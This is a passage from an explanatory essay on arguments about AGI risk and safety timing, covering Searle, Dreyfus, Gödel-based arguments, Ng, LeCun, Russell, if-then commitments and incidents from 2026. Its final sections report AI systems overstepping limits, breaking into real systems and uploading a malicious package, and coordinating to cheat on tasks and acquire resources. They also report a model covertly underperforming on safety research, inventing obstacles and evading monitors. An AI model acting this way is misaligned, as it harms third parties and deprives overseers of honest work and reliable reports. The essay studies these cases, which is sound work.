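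Bostrom did not predict that AI would be malicious. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a footnote in which he called the question of "true intentionality" irrelevant to his concerns. It also quotes Stuart Russell, who was worried about the alignment problem, not consciousness. Software can do damage without motives, as when faulty trading code lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012.

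In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts Searle's argument for the sake of discussion and shows that it does little to reduce the danger. A chess program that tunes itself by playing against itself may come to favor positions with both rooks on the c-file, though no one programmed it to. If Searle is right, the program has no real desire to put them there, only what Häggström calls a "z-desire", with "z" for zombie. It still moves the rooks to the c-file and beats its opponent. Similarly, a superintelligent machine with only a z-desire to wipe out humanity would be as dangerous as one with a real desire. Häggström adds that Searle admitted that a computer could in principle duplicate the complete outward behavior of a human brain, and such a computer could do anything a malicious person could do.

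A defender of Searle might say that human-level planning requires consciousness, and MIRI concedes that nobody can rule this out. But this is a claim about what unconscious machines can do, and the Chinese room can't support it, because the room does everything in writing that a Chinese speaker does. Searle also allowed that people might someday build an artificial brain that duplicates what real brains do, including being conscious. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) recounts his comparison between a computer model of a heart, which pumps nothing, and an artificial heart, which pumps blood.

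Searle's review also covered a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who considers true AI logically possible but utterly implausible. That is a claim about probability, so it leaves room for some overall risk. Floridi separates ability from intelligence even more sharply than Searle does. In a letter to The New York Review of Books responding to the review, he wrote that ordinary artifacts "outperform us in ever more tasks, despite being no cleverer than a toaster". They do so largely because people have reshaped the world to suit them, for example by moving much of life online. In his view, digital systems cannot think or know, and the pressing problem is what their surroundings enable them to do.

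Machines like these might be harmless wherever people had not adapted the world to them, but banks, power grids and laboratories already run on networked computers. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without leaving that environment.

### Dreyfus on rules, and Lucas and Penrose on Gödel

When Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, most AI researchers were trying to write human knowledge down as explicit rules. Dreyfus thought that skilled people act without consulting rules, as when an experienced driver sees a ball roll into the road and slows down in case a child follows it. A programmer could add a rule about balls, but would then need more rules about when it applies, such as whether it holds on a racetrack, and those rules would have exceptions too. In his view, people avoid this regress because their bodies and years of practice let them see what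 matters in a situation.

Chalmers replies that AI does not have to follow rules of this kind. Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system working below the level of symbols. Neural networks also work below that level, and engineers can build them. They learn from examples or practice. A computer running one still follows rules, but these are for multiplying and adding numbers, not for driving. Dreyfus's argument does concern ability, and the later success of learning systems suggests that he was largely right about hand-written rules, but his argument does not extend to machines that acquire skills in another way. If he was also right that skill requires a body, engineers can put a learning system in a robot.

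Lucas's 1961 argument uses a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. Let F be a set of axioms and rules of inference that a computer can apply and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical statement G that is true exactly when F does not prove G. If F is consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction from it, then F cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

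Suppose that a machine does mathematics by deriving theorems from a formal system F. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that F's Gödel sentence, G, is true, while the machine can never prove it. He held that the same argument applies to any other machine, and concluded that the human mind is not a machine. Penrose, a mathematical physicist, developed the argument further and suggested that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

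But the mathematician can see only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and ordinary systems of this kind can prove that conditional statement too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this reply in 1960, before Lucas's article appeared. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. A system that captured everything a person might accept in mathematics would be immensely complicated, and people sometimes accept things that contradict each other, so it is doubtful that anybody could know such a system to be consistent.

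Chalmers observes that even if Penrose is right, the brain is still a mechanical system, and engineers might build devices that use the same quantum processes. Penrose's argument also concerns an unusual ability. A machine that can't prove G may still be able to plan a cyberattack or design a virus. It may also be an excellent mathematician, because standard axioms suffice for nearly everything that mathematicians publish.

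### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the impossibility argument that bears most directly on danger. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* condenses that argument to three premises.

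1. To build AGI, engineers would have to emulate in software the kind of system that produces human-level intelligence.
2. That kind of system is a complex, dynamic one.
3. Nobody can model complex systems mathematically in a way that lets a computer emulate them.

A complex system in this sense has a steady supply of energy that keeps it from reaching equilibrium, a shifting boundary with its surroundings, and a tendency for tiny differences to grow into large ones. The brain and the weather are both examples. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare the best possible computer emulation of a human mind to a weather forecast, which only partially emulates the real weather. They add that machines will never have a will or consciousness, because nobody can model those mathematically either.

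The first premise is the weakest. Engineers may be able to get intelligent behavior without emulating a brain, just as aircraft designers did not have to emulate birds. The comparison with weather is also weaker than it seems. Forecasters want to know what one particular atmosphere will do, so a forecast fails if it describes a plausible storm that never arrives. AGI does not have to predict a particular brain's behavior, and its solution to an engineering problem may be just as good as a given engineer's even if it is different.

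Landgrebe and Smith can answer that an intelligent machine would also have to cope with complex systems such as markets and conversations. But people cope with these without accurate models, by guessing and correcting their mistakes. Landgrebe and Smith think that computers, as logic systems, depend on mathematical models in a way that people do not. To complete the argument, they need to show that rough models, improved by experience, will never be enough for a machine.

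Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that AGI was impossible because it would have to emulate human dialogue, which no program could do without a mathematical model of dialogue, and no such model was possible. Language models now converse fluently on almost any subject, which is evidence against this argument. They may not do everything that people do in dialogue, but even if they emulate it only partially, they can do a great deal.

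*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the book against two kinds of objection. The theoretical kind is that a computer can do whatever a brain does, because brains are physical and computers can simulate anything physical. Some critics support this with universal approximation theorems, by which a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Others appeal to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system. The essay concludes that none of this refutes the book. It has a point about the theorems, which don't establish how large the network must be or whether any training method would find it. The principle is a conjecture about physics. But the flaws in these arguments don't show that AGI is impossible.

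The other objection is that rising benchmark scores show that machines are acquiring general abilities. The essay replies that recent audits of how researchers design and run benchmarks seriously undermine this evidence.

The word "impossible" may also be too strong. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith show only a practical impossibility given current mathematical techniques, not a logical one. Smith made a similar point when their book came out, saying in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus, and that he did not expect one soon.

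If the argument is sound, it removes most of the danger from AGI, because no computer would match people at everything, but it does not remove the danger from machines that match or beat people at a few things. Carlsmith's APS systems, for example, need not match people at everything. Landgrebe and Smith accept that narrower AI can be very useful. Häggström's chess program also lacks the will that the argument says machines cannot have.

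### A proof that learning human behavior is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that the mind may be a computation and that a machine could in principle reproduce it. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. But they argue that nobody can create a human-like mind in practice, because finding the right program is computationally intractable: the time and data required soon become astronomical as the situations it must handle become more complex.

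They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any machine learning method, present or future. She draws as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of situations paired with human behaviors, and the data contain no errors. She must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, whose behavior is slightly more human-like than chance. For a situation s, let B be the set of all possible behaviors and Bₛ the set of behaviors that a person might show in that situation. The requirement is

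P(A(s) is in Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

where |B| is the number of behaviors in B, and n measures the complexity of the situations. If people might show 5 out of 100 possible behaviors, chance is 5%, and the program has to beat that by a margin ε(n). The margin can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia does not even have to succeed every time. She needs only a non-negligible probability of finding such a program.

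To prove that no efficient method can do this, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each sample in the problem pairs a string of bits x with a single bit y, and the samples are guaranteed to fit one of two cases. Either some short, efficient program always predicts y from x, or no short program predicts y noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown that telling these cases apart is intractable.

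Suppose Dr. Ingenia did have an efficient learning method. Anyone could then give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behavior, and test the resulting program on fresh samples. If the program did noticeably better than chance, the first case would be true, and if repeated attempts all failed, the second would almost certainly be true. This procedure would solve an intractable problem efficiently, so the learning method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human-like until someone tests it rigorously.

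Critics dispute the proof's assumption about the distribution D. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the proof first defines D as the distribution of human behavior, but then requires a method that works for any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples. Some of those distributions are impossible to learn, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to be hard to predict. Computer scientists have long known that no method can learn everything. The question is whether a method can learn human behavior, which is highly structured (chess players, for instance, make legal moves).

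Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing "human behavior" in the proof with "the correct labels of the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of images. The same mathematics would then "prove" that no machine can learn to label the pictures, but neural networks learned to do so years ago, partly because their design suited the structure of natural images. The argument would even "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

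Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by showing that human behavior includes cases as hard as the cryptographic one. People can carry out algorithms, but they can hold only a few things in mind at once. They also often write down intermediate steps, which would make the algorithms easier to learn if the data included those steps. Guerzhoy claims only that the proof leaves open whether human behavior is learnable.

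Even if the proof were repaired, it would have limited relevance to danger because it concerns only machines that behave like people. Dr. Ingenia's program counts as successful only if it does what a person might do. Chess programs win with moves that no grandmaster would consider. Similarly, a machine that learns by trial and error to run a company or break into a computer network does not need to match any distribution of human behavior. Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as covering "human-like or human-level" minds, but the theorem covers only human-like ones.

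### "Not by current methods"

Many skeptics make the more modest claim that AGI is possible but current methods will not produce it. The surveys discussed later show how many researchers doubt that larger versions of current systems would be enough. This view is compatible with everything Chalmers says. He listed brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning as possible routes to AI, and doubted that direct programming would work. Dreyfus's experience is a warning against concluding that AGI is impossible because one method fails. His criticism of hand-written rules held up, but researchers found another way to produce many of the skills he had in mind.

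A claim about current methods can be tested, and two results from 2026 bear on it. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out how to succeed in unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

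Anyone who took the March scores as evidence that current methods can't cope with novelty should have changed their mind by November. High scores on one test do not establish general intelligence, though, and developers can train for a test once they know what it is like. If developers changed how they train their models between March and November, a skeptic could still say that the March methods failed. But the claim would then cover only the methods in use when it was made, and because methods change every few months, it would be nearly useless as a forecast.

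The second result favors the skeptics. In August, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reported on two "shadow evaluations" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In each, they gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished research paper, so that it could not look up the answer. Researchers who had written the paper then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

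The authors rejected both AI-written papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One author complained that the agent had tested a few unsuccessful signals and jumped to the conclusion that no signal could work. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped them after small, inconclusive experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents' AI reviewers kept recommending rejection and identified many of the same faults as the humans. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

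The agents did much better at engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem without help. This surprised the project's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The same collaborators had given a median probability of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

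Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work and had their own preferred ways of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one evaluation with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures, so the failures were not due solely to the first model. Developers have since released stronger models, including some that did well on ARC-AGI-3. The evaluations are evidence of what agents could do in mid-2026, not of a permanent limit.

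The two results are compatible. An environment in ARC-AGI-3 has a definite solution, and an agent can learn from what happens when it acts. In open-ended research, nobody supplies a score, and the agent has to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing. Current systems may therefore improve quickly at tasks with a clear measure of success and more slowly at tasks that require judgment. This would delay AGI on definitions that include original research, but it would delay danger less, because many dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, have clear measures of success. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a known score.

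The table assumes that each argument is sound. Anyone less than certain of that should also allow for the chance of a flaw.

| Argument | What it would rule out | Does the danger survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle: manipulating symbols is not understanding | Understanding and consciousness that come merely from running a program | Yes, because the machine's behavior could be the same |
| Floridi: true AI is logically possible but utterly implausible | Nothing for certain, though machines that think would be very unlikely | Yes, from capable machines that do not think |
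| Dreyfus: skill does not reduce to rules | Human skill in machines that follow hand-written rules | Yes, from machines that learn |
| Lucas and Penrose: Gödel's theorem separates minds from machines | Computers that match human insight into certain mathematical statements | Yes, because planning and hacking do not require that insight |
| Landgrebe and Smith: nobody can model complex systems well enough | Computers that match human intelligence across the board | Mostly not from AGI, but yes from systems that excel at a few powerful tasks |
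| van Rooij and colleagues: learning human behavior is intractable | An efficient method of learning to behave like people | Yes, from capable machines that do not behave like people |
| Current methods will not produce AGI | AGI until someone finds better methods | Yes, though probably later |

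## Safety work before a design exists, and what present systems show

Someone can accept that AGI is possible and might be dangerous, and still think that nobody can do anything useful about the danger until engineers know how AGI will work. The best-known defenders of this practical claim are Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who helped create modern AI.

### Mars and the jet engine

Ng taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might settle Mars in a few centuries, and overcrowding might then kill some of them, but he thought working on the problem now was "just not productive". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands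 of years, which was too far away for him to know how to "productively work on that". He did not mind others trying, and Fortune (2016) quotes him as having no objection to committees on the subject as long as he did not have to sit on one.

Ng argues for waiting because AGI is distant and nobody would know what to do about it today. LeCun concentrates on the second reason. In June 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he compared worrying about their safety to asking in 1930, "How are you going to make a turbojet safe?" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). In an interview with TIME, *Yann LeCun*, he said that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a jet engine to blow up, but building a reliable one takes expertise and decades of fine tuning. He said researchers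 have not begun to solve the same problem for AI because "we don't even have a good design for a superintelligent AI system yet".

LeCun is right about the details. In 1930, nobody who worried about jets in general could have worked out how to cool a turbine blade. But the British engineer Frank Whittle filed a turbojet patent that January, so a design did exist on paper. Engineers had also learned from railway axles in the nineteenth century that repeated stress can crack metal, which applies to any aircraft. In 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air because their designers had underestimated how quickly repeated pressurization would crack the cabin. Knowledge from before the jet age was relevant to jet safety, though it was not enough.

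TIME's editors pointed out in a note to the interview that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that made air travel safe. Engineers could learn this way because they were still alive to investigate after every crash. Dafoe and Russell worry about deploying a system whose effects might be irreversible. LeCun answers that nobody would put a thousand people in an untested jet and send it across the Atlantic. He was still comparing AI with jets in October 2026, at a press event in Seoul covered in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said there that AI develops gradually in many fields, so a system with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. If so, the early failures will be small enough to learn from, but this is a prediction about machines that, in his own view, nobody yet knows how to design.

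To make those machines safe, LeCun proposes hard-wiring certain objectives into them so that they cannot produce any output that violates those objectives. He thinks writing these guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws. He has also said that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it", which requires somebody to assess the machine before building it. So LeCun does not hold the strict form of the practical claim. His argument supports the weaker view that most of the detailed engineering has to wait.

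His example is also a technology that turned out well. Engineers refined hydrogen airships for decades too, but airlines gave up on them after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937.

### Russell's replies

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell answered Ng with an asteroid analogy. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work on a solution, because nobody can say in advance how long the work will take. The right time to start depends on this lead time as well as on the date of arrival.

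A simple example shows how lead time affects the risk of finishing safety work too late. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 20 years or in 60, and that making it safe is equally likely to take 10 years of work or 30, regardless of when AGI arrives. If the work starts now, it will finish too late only if AGI comes early and the work is slow, which has a 25% chance. If it starts in 15 years, an early AGI leaves only five years for the work, so the chance of finishing too late rises to 50%. For someone who gives early arrival only a 10% chance, waiting still doubles the risk, from 5% to 10%.

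The asteroid analogy responds well to the objection that AGI is too far off to worry about, but poorly to the objection that there is no way to work on its safety yet. Astronomers would know the asteroid's path, and engineers could calculate how hard to push it. Ng complained that he had no comparable knowledge to work with, and starting early doesn't help if the early work produces no results.

Russell's other reply is stronger on this point. He notes that companies are already putting enormous resources into more capable AI, whereas nobody is about to move billions of people to Mars. A closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Engineers could work on the air supply before anyone had chosen a rocket, because what people need to breathe does not depend on the rocket. Some questions about AGI likewise depend more on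 people and institutions than on the design, such as who should have the authority to shut it down and how outsiders could check a company's safety claims.

Ng later became more curious about the subject. In *Existential Risk*, a letter to readers, he wrote that he was still unconvinced that AI could cause human extinction, but that he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind and was seeking out people who thought it could.

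### What early theory got right and wrong

Early safety work is wasted if AGI has a different design from the one researchers assumed. A researcher who spent the 1980s on the safety of hand-written rules would have learned little about neural networks. Waiting can also make the same work quicker, since an experiment on a real system may settle in a week what theorists had argued about for years.

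How much it matters if early safety work is wasted depends on how much of it there is. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, two of the main organizations studying the problem, each had an annual budget of about $1 million. At that scale, most of the work could fail and the rest could still justify the cost. The argument from waste is stronger against anything that occupies thousands of researchers or the public's attention. The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan makes a complaint of this kind in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview by Cerf (2026). He doesn't mind people discussing superintelligence as science fiction, but he thinks it is very harmful, including to young people, when it dominates the discourse.

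Russell's 2019 article sets out the early theory. In what he calls the "standard model" of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. He derives both the alignment problem and the incentive to avoid shutdown from this model. He adds that greater intelligence will not correct a bad objective, just as improving a self-driving car's driving will not make it refuse to go to certain addresses.

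The standard model only partly describes today's language models. Developers first train them to predict text, then adjust them using human ratings and tasks that a computer can score. Nobody gives the finished model one fixed objective to optimize, and the model can usually explain what a person meant by an ambiguous request. A common early example, a machine that carries out an instruction literally and disastrously, is a poor guide to a chatbot trained on millions of ordinary conversations. Early theorists also paid little attention to the possibility that an AI system would write out its reasoning in ordinary language, where people could check it.

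Other parts of the theory applied well to present systems. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he was working on AI risks as early as 2016. That year he and five colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever it sees no mess and therefore closes its eyes. AI agents now game tests of their work in similar ways. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe groups of agents at OpenAI that coordinated during the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and to obtain resources and internet access. The three writers campaign against building superintelligence and choose examples that support their case, but the early theory did predict that AI systems would cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

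Some early safety research was also useful in practice. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on people's judgments about which of two behaviors was better. They tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, and companies later used the same approach to turn text predictors into helpful assistants. Mathematical work on how an idealized agent should reason about itself has so far had much less influence on how companies train models. In 2015, it would have been hard to tell which research would prove useful.

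People who preferred to put off safety work also drew the wrong lesson from the designs of the time. Ng argued in 2015 that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. His evidence was that machine translation systems had been trained on far more text than any human could read, but were still much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Machine translation has since improved enormously.

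### If-then commitments

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what to do if a system acquires a certain ability. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, explains how in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain capability, a developer that has made such a commitment must delay release or further development until certain safeguards are in place.

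Karnofsky's main example of a "tripwire" is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If a model can do this, the developer may release it only in a form that would not give such advice even to a determined user, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not even keep the model. In practice, this probably means pausing development at the first signs that the tripwire is near.

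People can accept the commitment without agreeing on when, or whether, such a model will arrive. Those who expect it next year will think the commitment brings important protection soon, and those who expect it in a century, or never, will think it requires little more than some regular testing.

The tests do not require a finished design either. Karnofsky suggests one that researchers could run without any AI. Volunteers attempt a harmless task about as difficult as a step in making a weapon. Some of them can message a human expert, who plays the part of a future AI model, while the others have no such help. The comparison shows where expert advice would matter most, and may show that the supposed danger is not real.

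Karnofsky acknowledges that testers can probably never rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, because a different prompt or additional tools might reveal it, and that many of today's tests may soon look ill-conceived. He also doubts that voluntary commitments will stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and thinks governments will eventually have to enforce the commitments.

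### One threshold from test to consequence

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, in September 2023, and 11 others have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, according to Anthropic's policy page. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes one of its thresholds as the point where AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The reason for such a threshold is that safety researchers, regulators and everyone else would then have half as long to react to each advance.

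Determining whether a model has crossed this threshold requires estimating how fast capabilities are improving and how much of the improvement is due to AI, so an exam is not enough. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and helped Karnofsky develop the idea of such policies, attempted this with access to Anthropic's internal data. On November 5, 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

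The same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examines Anthropic's own assessment from August 2026. METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had as of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, almost four months after that date, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold by itself. Zinner points out that both conclusions can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

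Under Karnofsky's 2024 scheme, the developer would now have to show that its safeguards were ready or stop. Anthropic had loosened that kind of requirement in version 3.0 of its own policy, in February 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, reasoning that holding back alone would not make the world safer while competitors continued. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, and published risk reports with rules for external review.

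On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei presents these as voluntary steps and says that no incident prompted the delay, though they resemble the actions a company might promise in an if-then commitment, which states in advance what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. A company that chooses its response after crossing the threshold can still act well, but outsiders don't have the assurance that an advance commitment would have given them.

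Karnofsky supported the change, and according to Mowshowitz he now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he explains that the original purpose was to make companies hurry to prepare safeguards, which required only that falling short would be embarrassing. GovAI's analysts think it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to retain promises it will not follow, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. Competition and the difficulty of measurement weakened these commitments, while ignorance of AGI's design, the obstacle that Ng and LeCun emphasize, played little part.

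### Noticing too late

Geoffrey Irving worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and now holds the same position at Resolution. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (October 2026), he put the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. This number, which he does not claim is precise, reflects several basic disagreements about AI. He expects them to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause AI development now.

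Irving's argument is a problem for if-then commitments, which work only if people notice in time that the condition has been met. They need enough time between the first warning and the danger to run tests, agree on what the results mean and build the safeguards. Suppose a company sets its threshold 12 months before the danger, assuming the usual pace of progress. If progress then doubles in speed, the company has six months. METR thinks a delay in noticing of nearly four months is plausible, which would leave about two months for everything else.

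Tests may also be wrong in ways that more time would not fix. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that they might recognize tests more often than expected. Reed's summary of an interview with Irving adds that all the evidence for companies' alignment plans comes from models that are still subhuman in important respects.

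Even a clear warning may have no effect, because people are good at finding reasons why the threshold they have just reached was the wrong one. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers what thresholds people would have written in 2020, such as an AI that appeared to deceive its developers or to pretend to be aligned. Models have since done or nearly done everything on the list, and development has continued.

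Still, the objection isn't enough to justify Irving's pause. His disagreements include what future systems will be motivated to do, which is very hard to measure, while many thresholds concern what a system *can* do. If thresholds are likely to be noticed late, companies can set them lower. A pause also faces the same problem with competitors that led Anthropic to loosen its policy. Someone who puts the risk at 1% faces Irving's unresolved disagreements too, and may reasonably prefer less drastic measures.

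### Preparing without a threshold

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust numerical estimates of existential risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that the idea of superintelligence helps predict what will happen. Because others disagree, they look for policies that would help whoever is right. They recommend research on risks, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory incident reporting, more technical expertise in government, and helping defenders, such as maintainers of important software, use AI to find flaws before attackers do.

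They call the general approach resilience, meaning improving society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Resilience does not depend on anyone noticing a threshold. An email filter that catches fraudulent messages works whether a person, a current model or some future AGI wrote them, so engineers can improve it without knowing the design of AGI.

But some resilience measures help in one future and do harm in another. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, because this would create single points of failure and leave defenders with fewer tools. Karnofsky sees a case for forbidding the open release of a model that has crossed his weapons tripwire, because release would let anyone remove its safeguards. Policymakers cannot follow both pieces of advice for the same model. Resilience also assumes that society survives the first disaster, which Irving doubts.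 This makes it only a partial response to the risk of extinction, though it is a good response to the many lesser dangers.

### What present systems have done

Some researchers want to see examples from current systems before they will discuss the dangers of AGI, and by late 2026 companies had published quite a few.

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that the environment was simulated, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence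 that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

LeCun drew a different lesson from the summer's incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called the incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked, and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

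Both explanations can be correct. A better sandbox would have prevented the break-ins, and a model that gave the evidence more weight would have stopped on its own. The disagreement matters more for future systems. If containment is the whole problem, engineers can solve it with the iterative refinement that LeCun expects, whatever the model is like. But a useful AGI would presumably have to work outside a sandbox, with access to real money, networks and equipment, and its behavior there would depend on what it had learned to do in training.

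The incidents show that a capable system can cause harm without malice, and that its developers can be wrong about where it is operating. They do not show that the models wanted power or would resist shutdown, because the testers had assigned them to attack systems. They also do not show how common such behavior is, because companies publish the failures but rarely report how many runs had none.

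OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a problem that is harder to blame on poor containment. After seeing the model GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research, OpenAI's staff gave it matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research on capabilities. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. It did not tell anyone that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the problem.

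The underperformance was associated with ethical doubts that the model expressed about the work, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI says that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. The model seems to have acquired something like scruples in training and to have acted on them without saying so. This behavior is very different from that of Russell's machine with a badly specified objective, and it is not evidence of a plan to gain power. Early theorists warned that a system might conceal its behavior from its developers, but few would have guessed that it might do so because of ethical doubts.

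The finding also weakens LeCun's comparison with jets. Engineers can refine a machine only when they notice that it is failing. A dial shows when a jet engine loses a third of its thrust, but an AI system that works less hard on safety could slow the research meant to find such faults. OpenAI eventually noticed the gap and could then measure it, so iterative refinement has not failed here, though it was slower and less reliable than the comparison suggests.

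How much these cases should change an estimate of the conditional risk depends on how much more likely they are if AGI would be catastrophic than if it would not. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks the cases are twice as likely if AGI would be catastrophic should raise the estimate to about 18%. LeCun would presumably say that careless engineering makes the cases about equally likely either way, in which case the estimate should stay at 10%.

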